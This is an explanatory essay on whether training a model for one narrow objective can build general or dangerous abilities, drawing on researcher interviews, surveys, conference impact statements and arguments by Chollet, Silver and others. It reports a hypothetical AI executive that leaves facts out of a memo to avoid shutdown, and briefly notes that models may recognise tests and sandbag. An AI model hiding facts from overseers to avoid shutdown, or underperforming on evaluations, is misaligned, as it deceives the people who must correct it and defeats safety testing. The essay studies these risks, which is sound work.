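# How researchers judge whether a narrow training objective builds general dangerous capabilities

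## What the judgement says and the five steps it rests on

Developers train an AI model by scoring its output and adjusting the model to improve the score. That score is the model's *training objective*. A *narrow objective* scores one kind of task, such as winning a board game, working out the shape of a protein or predicting the next word of a text. People who assess the risks of AI often reason that because developers trained a model only for X, it has no general dangerous capability. This reasoning is the *inference from narrow training*. It is close to common sense, but one familiar system supports it and another counts against it.

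The training objective of a Go program is to win. Training strengthens the choices that led to wins, and the finished program plays Go better than any human and does nothing else. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use Go as their example of a single-purpose model, one that developers trained for a single well-defined task.

A language model starts from an objective that is no more complicated. At its core, as Harding and Sharadin describe it, is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the function to reduce the quantity

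−log p(next token | preceding tokens)

averaged over a very large body of text, so that the model gives a higher probability p to whatever in fact came next. The formula contains nothing about translation or programming, yet models with this objective turned out to translate and to write code. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a further example of such breadth: OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

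Both objectives fit on one line, so the simplicity of the objective cannot be what separates the Go player from the chatbot.

### What developers train on, and in what order

A training objective has no effect until developers apply it to *data* or an *environment*. A language model trains on data, which is text from across the internet, including source code and documents in two languages side by side. A Go program trains in an environment, which consists of a board and a set of rules, and each move produces a new position.

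Large models also go through several stages of training, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *fine-tuning*, developers then train the model on a smaller, more specific set of tasks. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to copy example answers. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it tries out answers or actions, and training rewards those that score well. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct.

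A Go program that learns from scratch goes through only the RL stage. A chatbot has usually gone through every training stage, each with a different objective, so "trained only for X" can describe just the last few weeks of its training. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe Gemini Deep Think as specialised for mathematical problem-solving, but it is a version of Gemini, Google's general model. It was one of the systems that reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

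### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they take no position on whether models are agents. In their account, an evaluator needs a set of queries and a rule for what counts as success to test a capability. The choice of queries matters a great deal. If someone can spot forged vases from one Chinese dynasty, that is evidence that they can spot forgeries from another only so far as the vases are alike. Similarly, a model's Go rating does not show whether it is capable at chemistry.

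*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines the presence of a capability in terms an evaluator can compute. Let m be the score on a query q with a prompt p. The capability is present if the average of m, over many queries and many ways of prompting, stays well above a baseline τ even when the wording changes slightly.

A *general capability* is the ability to do well on many kinds of task, including ones that training did not include. In an interview with Filan, Ngo gives three signs of it: coping with a wide range of environments, learning a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days or months. Ngo thinks these are related because a system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but needs more than memory when tasks are long, settings vary or data is scarce.

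A *dangerous capability* is an ability, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or designing toxic molecules, that could enable large-scale harm. A model's capabilities are distinct from those of its user. Harding and Sharadin point out that a model might be unable to create malware even though an inexperienced programmer could do so with the model's help.

*Disposition* is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes the same distinction. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the code lists risks from capabilities, such as offensive hacking, separately from risks from "propensities", such as lawlessness or misalignment with human intent.

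Several well-known arguments about narrow systems concern disposition, though readers can easily mistake them for arguments about capability. TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar* reports technology policy researcher Milton Mueller's view that developers always train or direct AI systems toward specific goals and that the systems do not spontaneously decide what they want. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* makes a more careful case using AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It argues that a system needs beliefs about the world and desires about how the world should be in order to act. Experience can correct beliefs, but new desires can come only from existing desires or an outside influence. AlphaZero's desire to bring the pieces on a chessboard into a winning position can produce the narrower desire to make a particular move, but not a desire to make paper clips, however strong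 the program becomes. The paper concludes that a specialised system cannot turn itself into a general agent.

Even if all of that is right, the conclusion covers only what AlphaZero would pursue if left alone. It doesn't address what a person who already has a goal could do with a model, which is the concern in cases of misuse. The argument also excludes changes that come from outside. The paper counts natural selection as an outside influence, so further training would presumably count too.

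In the paper-clip thought experiment, by contrast, a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips improves without limit and ends up treating everything, including humans, as raw material. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), who summarise the experiment, object that the books behind such arguments hardly engage with the AI technology of the time. A goal that takes few words to state may still bear on many situations. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that making paper clips is a broader goal than winning at chess, because almost anything in the world could affect the number of paper clips, whereas only chess moves affect a chessboard.

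### Four things that "narrow" can describe

"Narrow" can describe the objective, the data, the resulting abilities or the permitted use, and the standard vocabulary does not distinguish these senses. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines narrow AI as AI *designed* to perform one task or a few very similar ones, and general-purpose AI as AI that *can* perform a variety of tasks. A model designed for one task but able to do twenty could fit both definitions.

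With the text predictor, only the objective is narrow. The data covers nearly everything people write about, and the abilities are broad too.

A model trained on narrow data can still have abilities that extend some way beyond its original task. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules and learned only from data about such molecules. Bengio and colleagues still class it and the genome model Evo 2 as general-purpose, because people can adapt such models to other jobs. Models trained to predict protein structure also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design cyclic peptides. These jobs all lie within one science, so such models are much less general than a chatbot.

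Abilities can stay narrow even when the training was large and the data varied. The EU's AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models, and the European Commission uses the amount of computation in training as a rough first sign that a model is general-purpose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold corresponds to what developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The law firm Freshfields notes that models for speech transcription or image upscaling don't count as general-purpose even if they pass the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives weather modelling as another likely exclusion and criticises the Commission for never defining the "significant generality" on which the classification depends. Transcription is the most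 instructive example because the recordings may cover every subject people talk about, yet the model can only transcribe them.

Permitted use is the loosest sense. Bengio and colleagues mention a customer-service chatbot that one company builds on another company's general model. The chatbot may have instructions to discuss only deliveries and refunds, and filters that enforce them. Harding and Sharadin treat such instructions and filters as background conditions outside the model itself. On that view, the restrictions limit what customers can get from the chatbot but don't remove any of the underlying model's abilities.

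### The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the inference from narrow training has five steps.

1. The objective is narrow.
2. Training builds only what the objective rewards.
3. What training builds does not transfer to other tasks.
4. Only general systems are dangerous.
5. If general ability did appear, tests would show it before it did harm.

Steps 1 to 3 lead to the claim that the model has no general capability, and step 4 leads from that claim to the conclusion that it is safe. Step 5 is a fallback for detecting general ability that may be present if step 2 or step 3 is wrong. It offers no protection if step 4 is wrong, because a tester may correctly find no general ability in a specialised chemistry model and still not know whether it can design a poison.

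Steps 2 and 3 look alike, but one can fail while the other holds. For example, training a model on long mathematical proofs rewards careful reasoning over many stages. Step 2 holds if the training produces that reasoning. Step 3 concerns whether the same reasoning then helps the model find flaws in software.

Each step requires different kinds of evidence. For step 1, the developer's records of which objective was used, on which data and at which stage should be enough, but outsiders seldom see them. Bengio and colleagues find that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most of the advanced models, especially those used only internally. An outsider who calls a model "trained only for mathematics" is usually relying on the company's description.

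Step 2 is partly theoretical. Theorists can ask whether a system could score well without a *world model*, which is internal information that lets it predict how its environment will respond to actions. The rest depends on observing models. Researchers look for *emergent capabilities*, which are abilities that appear in larger or longer-trained models although no one targeted or predicted them. They can also examine a model's internal workings, which Harding and Sharadin accept as evidence about ability alongside its outputs.

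*Transfer*, the subject of step 3, is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. It can be positive, zero or negative. Researchers can measure it directly by training a model on one domain and comparing its performance on other domains before and after. A method's success in many fields is much weaker evidence of transfer. According to a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, people have applied IBM's Watson and DeepMind's AlphaGo to new areas, but each application is still narrow in scope. If engineers train a new system for each area, their success shows that the method is general, but not that training in one area changed a model's performance in another.

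The useful evidence for step 4 would come from specialised systems whose single skill is itself hazardous. For each system, researchers would ask how much a person with bad intentions could do with that skill alone. An obvious place to start is the design of new toxic molecules, which Harding and Sharadin include among the capabilities that evaluators want to know about.

Step 5 is already official practice for the most advanced general models. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, companies that sign up agree to run lighter evaluations at set points during development and a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The evidence to collect is a record of what testers found, when they found it, and what came to light only later. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results do not reliably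 predict how useful or how risky a system will be in practice. Tests often overstate practical usefulness, which errs on the side of caution. But models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and some may "sandbag", or perform below their ability, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

Step 5 treats failed tests as reassurance, so they need particular care. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against concluding from a single failed item that a capability is missing, because the cause may be a chance slip in generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answer. Even consistent failure has two possible explanations. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes *absent* capabilities, which a model can acquire only through further training, from *latent* ones, which the right prompt or a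 direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring out. Telling them apart takes *elicitation*, the effort testers make, with prompts, tools or fine-tuning, to get the best performance from a model. A low score after an afternoon of plain questions is therefore much weaker evidence that an ability is absent than a low score after weeks of determined elicitation.

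## What AI researchers say when asked: interviews, surveys and impact statements

People who rely on the idea that training for a narrow objective can build general ability usually state it in a single sentence, though a few have defended parts of it in print. The evidence on how common the idea is among AI researchers comes from interviews, surveys and the impact statements that a large conference once required authors to write about their own papers. None of these studies reports a question about the idea itself. Researchers answered questions about when general AI will arrive, whether a clever system would resist shutdown, or what worries them most, so readers have to infer their view from those answers.

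### Whether a system gets only what its objective rewards

The most detailed answers come from interviews with 97 AI researchers that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, conducted in February and March 2022. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML 2021, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. ChatGPT came out later that year, so the interviews are best read as a record of what researchers thought before its release.

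Gates put two arguments to the interviewees, both about an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit. In the misspecification argument, designers cannot write down exactly what they want, and the system pursues what they wrote. In the shutdown argument, people must approve the system's big plans based on a one-page memo. The system notices that some facts lead them to shut it down, so it leaves those facts out. It does this because it can't make a profit if it is off, not because anyone gave it a drive to survive.

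Opinion on the shutdown argument was split, sometimes within one person. Of the 91 people with a recorded answer, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 51 called it invalid at some point, so at least 15 must have done both. Those who rejected it most often said that nobody would design the loss function that way, or that humans or other AI systems would be watching. (A loss function is a training objective written as an error for training to reduce.)

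The reply about the loss function resembles step 2, the claim that training builds only what the objective rewards, but it concerns disposition rather than capability. If training does work this way, whoever writes the objective controls the result. The reply also doesn't answer the memo story well, because the profit objective doesn't mention shutdown. It works only if designers can write an objective that rules out tactics like those in the memo story, which is hard according to the misspecification argument.

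In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, a computational neuroscientist said the danger was "very dependent on the objective function" and found it ridiculous that anyone would have a robot chief executive maximise profit instead of happiness. In the same answer, the interviewee then said that very simple objectives have pathological consequences in large, complex systems, and compared this to image recognisers that change their answer completely after a tiny change to the picture. It is hard to say whether the interviewee accepted or rejected the argument.

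The counts depend on tags, and one person, who had not done the interviewing, assigned most of them without blinding. Gates corrected some but did not check them all. Gates also left out some questions when an interviewee seemed unlikely to be interested. Many of the answers were probably improvised. In a comment under Gates (2022), *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the world 50 years ahead or heard of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some months later, about half of the interviewees said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

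Answers differed somewhat between fields, subject to those cautions. The table gives the share of people in each field who never called an argument valid. Each person's field comes from their website and Google Scholar profile.

| Field | People | Did not accept the misspecification argument | Did not accept the shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |
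| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Robotics | 8 | 38% | 50% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 18% | 29% |

The groups are too small, and the results depend too much on how researchers are labelled, to conclude that people who build systems for one job, such as recognising images, are more sceptical. When the project switched to people's own descriptions of their work, the share of deep-learning researchers who did not accept the misspecification argument rose from 35% to 55%. Under either labelling, vision researchers were among the more sceptical groups and safety researchers among the least.

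Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, and found that 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), people in industry averaged 3.50 and safety researchers 2.57. Field had emailed 1,090 people, about 10% of whom replied, and warns that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so.

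Field's results are not independent of Gates's, because Field based the survey on Gates's interviews. Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of the interviews, then turned the nine leading objections into survey statements. The survey can therefore show how far other researchers share the objections Gates heard, but it was unlikely to reveal new ones.

A free-text answer in Field's survey shows why the 37% is weak evidence about capability. The respondent wrote that current language models have "a broad understanding" but lack depth, and have no motivations or objectives of their own. This person could agree that AIs are tools and still believe that a simple objective had produced broad, if shallow, ability.

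Step 1, that the objective is narrow, hardly comes up in the interviews, surveys or impact statements. Gates stipulated that the chief executive had a single goal, and nobody had to say what a real system is trained on or how many stages its training has.

### Whether skill in one area spreads to others

The answers closest to step 3, that what training builds does not transfer to other tasks, come from a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies what AI researchers expect of their field. It asked machine-learning researchers how far people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding the research. Of the 118 people who answered, 74 described the misunderstandings they had in mind. Grace (2017) sorted these descriptions and thought that three of the categories expressed the same view. On this view, AI's impressive examples are a large fraction of what it can do, it often fails on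 slight variations of them, and it can handle only problems that people have specified very well. Building a machine that could go out into the world and live successfully, even as a rat, would be a wildly ambitious goal.

Grace called this summary a guess. The question also encouraged such answers because it was about other people's mistakes. The summary fairly describes a Go program, and game-playing programs were among the most impressive systems at the time, but it doesn't describe a language model that translates, writes code and answers questions about chemistry.

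In a 2022 interview, Gates offered GPT-3 as a counterexample before asking about general AI, pointing out that it could generate text and do some translation, coding and mathematics. The neuroscientist was not persuaded, and replied that current tools were "very, very successful in the limited domains that they operate in", but that this did not mean they had scaled to general AI, and that they broke down in obvious places outside those domains. The neuroscientist added that rapid growth might later level off, and that general intelligence would probably need new hardware and systems with bodies that learn while they perceive.

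The neuroscientist's answer is compatible with GPT-3 being able to do several things. The question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gates described as a system with the cognitive abilities to replace people in all current jobs, and GPT-3 was nowhere near general by that standard. But the inference from narrow training depends on a stronger claim, that training for one thing doesn't produce other abilities that matter. GPT-3 was already some evidence against that claim.

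Field's survey has the same difficulty. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on the five-point scale, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar survey result, in which 76% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

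Field's statement about existing paradigms is the closest these surveys come to the inference, but it doesn't test it, for two reasons. A paradigm can include training on many objectives, so the statement isn't about narrow ones. And a model could be good at finding flaws in software long before it outdid the best scientists, so a researcher could reject the statement and still expect a model trained only on mathematics to become a capable hacker. To test the inference, a survey would have to name an objective and its data and ask what else the model would learn to do.

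Most of the doubt seems to be about present methods rather than general AI itself. Three quarters of Gates's interviewees said at some point that AGI would arrive eventually. The 22% who thought it never would most often said they couldn't see it coming from current progress. In O'Donovan and colleagues' summer 2024 survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed.

Working in the field that produced GPT-3 did not much help researchers predict when AGI would arrive. None of the dozen or so language researchers Gates interviewed settled on a date for it within 50 years.

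### Whether only general systems are dangerous

Many researchers seem to disagree with the inference in step 4. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses; they put the response rate at 7.6%. One question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, while nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One respondent had no fear of a rogue superintelligence but worried about people deploying far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said misuse concerned them more than AGI with the wrong goals.

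The 3% leaves out anyone who takes extinction seriously but worries more about something else, such as disinformation, because respondents were asked for a single worry. The answers about misuse show that many researchers see serious harm coming from systems well short of superintelligence. But respondents wrote about "AI" and seldom said which kind, so their answers don't show that they fear specialised systems in particular.

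People may judge their own work more leniently. The neuroscientist told Gates that computational neuroscience was not really contributing to the problem, and that they would be much more concerned if it were. Gates agreed, and expected the danger to come from companies trying to build AGI.

Broader impact statements are a much larger record of what researchers say about their own work. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include one, covering possible benefits and harms to society. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300. In 27 of them (9%), the authors said or implied that because their work was theoretical it had no foreseeable consequences, or no negative or ethical ones. In another 30 (10%), the authors described their work as theoretical or its consequences as indirect,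 but still discussed possible effects. One of these statements, for example, said the work could help people design security tools that prevent leaks of private information.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, covered all 1,898 papers. They treated any statement longer than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They counted 185 papers (10%) as opting out, 45 of which were borderline. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 24% for optimisation papers, but only 2% for applications papers.

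Authors almost always discussed consequences in applied papers. If they had been reasoning from narrowness, we would expect them to do so less often, since someone who has built a system for one medical task could have said that it does nothing else. Neither analysis reports a group of authors who gave specialisation as their reason for having nothing to say. The official guidance didn't suggest that reason either. Ashurst and colleagues report that NeurIPS allowed authors to write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen".

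Nanayakkara and colleagues found 46 statements that discussed how well a method generalises. Most presented this as a benefit, though one team said that a method with more applications also raised serious privacy concerns. These statements describe the generality of a method rather than of a single trained model, as does the reuse of Watson and AlphaGo in new areas.

The closest thing to a defence of specialised work came from a paper on a system that reconstructs human bodies in three dimensions from ambiguous images. The paper argued that the system was unlikely to make misuse easier because it improved on existing capabilities but did not introduce "a radical new capability in machine learning". This argument is about how much one paper adds to what people can already do, so it would apply equally well to a small improvement in a very general model.

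It is unclear how much thought went into the shortest impact statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. The vast majority of those had spent less than two hours on the statement. Some said their theoretical work was so far from any application that they could only speculate, and one respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." NeurIPS had supplied a sentence for authors who foresaw no societal consequence, and some used it. An author who wrote "Not applicable" may have believed it or may have wanted to return to technical work.

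"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", which introduced GPT-3, had the longest impact statement, at 4,337 words. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis. They, at least, did not treat next-word prediction as a reason to expect no wider effects. The following year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

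### Whether someone would notice in time

Step 5, that tests would reveal general ability before it did harm, has considerable support among the sceptics. Oversight was one of the two most common reasons for rejecting Gates's shutdown argument. A common reply to the misspecification argument was that people will test AI systems, catch the problems and add safeguards before release.

Field also asked about a cruder safeguard, shutting systems down, and 35% of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Academics averaged 2.93 on the five-point scale and safety researchers 1.29. Agreement was also lower among people who knew the safety literature. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about risk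 comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, but the correlation is weak (−0.25), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

An off switch is a poor substitute for step 5, which requires testers to find an ability before anyone uses it. The switch helps only after someone has noticed bad behaviour. A model that writes working malware because a user asked for it is not misbehaving in the sense used in most of these questions, so its developer might see no reason to switch it off.

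The neuroscientist doubted that current tools would become general, but was not confident that anyone could inspect them. In the neuroscientist's view, most machine-learning techniques are poor at showing what a network is doing, and companies and conferences reward people for beating a competitor's score rather than for finding out.

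## Arguments about whether skill at one task shows general ability

Gates's interviewees mostly answered on the spot, but a few critics of AI forecasts have argued at length in print for something close to the inference from narrow training. They all object that people who see a machine do one difficult thing well tend to assume it can do much more.

### Why success at a hard task proves little

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI forecasters for counting every improvement in a program as progress towards AI. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

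Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that it is a fallacy to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general AI, and gives as examples the claims made about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3. Mitchell adds that high scores can mislead because neural networks are prone to *shortcut learning*, in which they pick up statistical associations that give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The names of tests make scores more misleading, since a program that outscores people on a "reading comprehension" dataset has not shown that it can comprehend whatever it reads.

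GPT-3 fits awkwardly on that list. Mitchell's paper opens by naming conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to develop than people expected, and ChatGPT came out the following year. Like the neuroscientist's reply to Gates, the first-step fallacy concerns the distance to human-level AI, not whether a model has picked up unintended abilities.

In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's main AI laboratory, distinguishes an AI system's performance on a task from its competence. If a person says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume that the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. A program that labels photos may produce the same caption but be unable to answer any questions. Brooks had already made this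 argument in his essay *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015).

Brooks was right about the photo labellers of 2017. Today's chatbots can both caption the photo and answer the questions, but their developers trained them on far more than labelled photos. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Brooks drew. A caption alone isn't enough to judge what else a system can do, and it helps to know what data the system was trained on.

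The viewpoint in Communications of the ACM argues that AI systems are too narrow to threaten humanity. It rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale that AI is climbing, and describes AI systems as very expert in very narrow areas and useless elsewhere. Deep Blue, for example, could not even move its own chess pieces. On this view, the real danger is that individuals could be harmed when people trust such systems too much, as when a medical program recommends the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range.

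The viewpoint then allows an exception that is a problem for step 4. A "dumb" machine could threaten humanity if people let it launch weapons of mass destruction. The author was among the computer scientists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan of 1983, partly because a moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off false alarms in early-warning systems. The danger comes from the authority people give the machine, so its lack of general ability is no protection.

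Ngo has noted that people once thought of chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the program that mastered it was essentially useless for real-world tasks. Systems that were nowhere near generalising to anything else then mastered Go, StarCraft, Dota 2 and protein folding. In 2021, Ngo expected this pattern to last until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many other white-collar jobs. That forecast has been only partly right so far, since the mathematics system Gemini Deep Think is a version of a general model. Still, the earlier cases show that experts have repeatedly overestimated how much generality a task requires.

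### Chollet on skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at chess is evidence of general ability in a person but not necessarily in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn other things. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed what psychologists had found in chess players, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a chess program would need all of these. Chollet replies that humans use these abilities to play chess, but a program can take shortcuts that bypass them.

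Developers can raise a program's skill at a task by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying more training data. Chollet illustrates the second method with a lookup table that stores a very large number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its move. With enough stored situations, it will play very well. But its ability to generalise depends entirely on the rule for what counts as similar, and more data does not change that rule. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 were conceptually close to such a table, and cited OpenAI's Dota 2 program, which non-champions learned to beat within days of its public release.

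If developers can buy skill, a test of general ability has to take account of what they spent. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. The definition also considers how far each task departs from the training for it. Chollet calls this *generalisation difficulty*:

GD = H(S | S_train) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does well enough on the final test, and S_train is the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. H(S) measures the information in S as the length of the shortest program that could produce it. H(S | S_train) is the length of the shortest program that could produce S given S_train. GD is zero when S_train already passes the test, and close to one when S_train is almost no help in producing S. The lookup table succeeds only where GD is low, so its success is little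 evidence of intelligence.

No general procedure can compute H, so the formula clarifies the idea but does not provide a test. For that, Chollet offers the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that people find easy and that need little specialised knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that systems with similar ARC accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and takes this as support for Chollet. The support is indirect, because the figure comes from an analysis of cost, while Chollet's definition concerns built-in knowledge and experience.

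Chollet shows that skill at one task is not evidence of general ability. This gives only limited support to the inference that a narrowly trained model lacks general ability, which requires evidence that the ability is absent. Chollet doesn't claim that it is absent, and writes that a learning machine "certainly *may* be intelligent".

A system could also learn inefficiently and still be dangerous. If a developer used enormous amounts of data to train a model in each of chemistry, persuasion and hacking, the model would score badly on Chollet's measure, but someone could use it to do a great deal of harm. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related observation that a system can outdo an educated adult on tasks that depend on knowledge and still score near the bottom on the unfamiliar reasoning that ARC isolates.

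### One reward in a rich environment

The best-known argument on the other side comes from DeepMind. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving to maximise a reward.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, collect them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Hunger is a simple signal, but satisfying it in a complicated forest takes perception, planning, memory and some social skill. The paper also describes an imaginary artificial agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect very large numbers of pebbles, the agent might study tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help or found a company. The paper suggests that the choice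 of reward hardly matters, because many different rewards in a rich environment would call for similar abilities.

The paper also suggests why a lookup table would not work for the squirrel. An agent's memory cannot hold everything it would need for every possible life, so it has to learn from the life it gets. An early human, for example, might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have faced locusts, war or blindness. Chollet's table depends on training that covers nearly every situation, which he agrees is impractical for jobs such as driving.

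Silver and colleagues also agree with the critics that training on Go does not produce broad ability, which they expect only from environments closer in complexity to the natural world. They call Go a "simple environment", in which maximising wins produced a variety of specialised abilities. When DeepMind applied the same method to chess, the method produced a different set.

Several critics responded directly to Silver and colleagues' paper. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and criticises the paper for repeating it instead of giving specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation does not explain knowledge, perception, language and much else, and that it overlaps with radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward.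 Silver and colleagues had anticipated this comparison and said that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build and use internal states. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute that a single number can serve as the reward.

The complaint about evidence is fair. The paper's squirrel example is a product of evolution, and its pebble-collecting agent is hypothetical. The working systems it describes play Atari games or grip objects, and the paper concedes that their environments are far narrower than nature. It also offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. An agent that collected pebbles on an industrial scale would need many abilities, but real training might stall at an agent that only picks up pebbles from the nearest beach.

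Most of these objections, though, dispute whether reward is "enough" to explain all of intelligence. The inference from narrow training to narrow abilities is doubtful if a single reward produces even one dangerous ability that nobody requested, which is a much weaker claim. A talent for persuading people to collect pebbles might be such an ability.

### Tasks too varied to memorise

AI safety researchers Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett base their argument on the difficulty of projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. They argue that only a tiny share of possible action sequences would succeed at such a project. Developers can specify the project only by its outcome because nobody knows the steps, and the obstacles differ from one another and from anything in training.

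No one could list in advance every obstacle a system might meet in pursuing an outcome, or store a solution to each. It takes less computation to build a system that works out what to do when it meets an obstacle. Such a system must be able to recognise which actions lead towards the outcome. If it has overcome a hundred varied obstacles this way, it can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. New science also requires facts and skills that do not exist when training ends. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do calculations that are otherwise too hard. An AI that could do comparable work would need the general capability to acquire skills that nobody had trained into it.

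One objection is that people also said chess required general ability. Gillen and Barnett have a partial answer, since they define hard tasks by their properties rather than by how hard humans find them. Predicting a protein's structure sounds like new science, but it would not count as hard under their definition because the input and output always have the same form and developers have many solved examples to train on. The definition risks becoming unfalsifiable, because whenever a specialised system succeeds, a defender could say that the task was not varied enough. The argument is therefore useful only if someone classifies the task beforehand.

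They also assume that one system does most of the project. The viewpoint in Communications of the ACM instead predicts a coalition of narrow systems, with people coordinating them and taking over when a system can't handle a task. Gillen and Barnett reply that research would then go little faster than people could understand it. That may be true, and it gives developers a reason to want general systems, but it doesn't show that a narrow objective will produce them.

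### Chess, mathematics and other closed domains

Defenders of the inference can accept much of this and still say that it doesn't apply to the system they are assessing. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks calls chess a closed world, where the players see everything and no unexpected piece can appear. Roads are an open world, where a driver may meet a tornado, a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam, and people cope by using abilities that have nothing to do with driving. Brooks says that a system without such general abilities would need training for each of these rare events.

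Like Silver and colleagues, Brooks thinks that an open environment requires general ability. Brooks concludes that developers should restrict where they use AI, while Silver and colleagues conclude that a reward-maximising agent in such an environment might acquire that ability.

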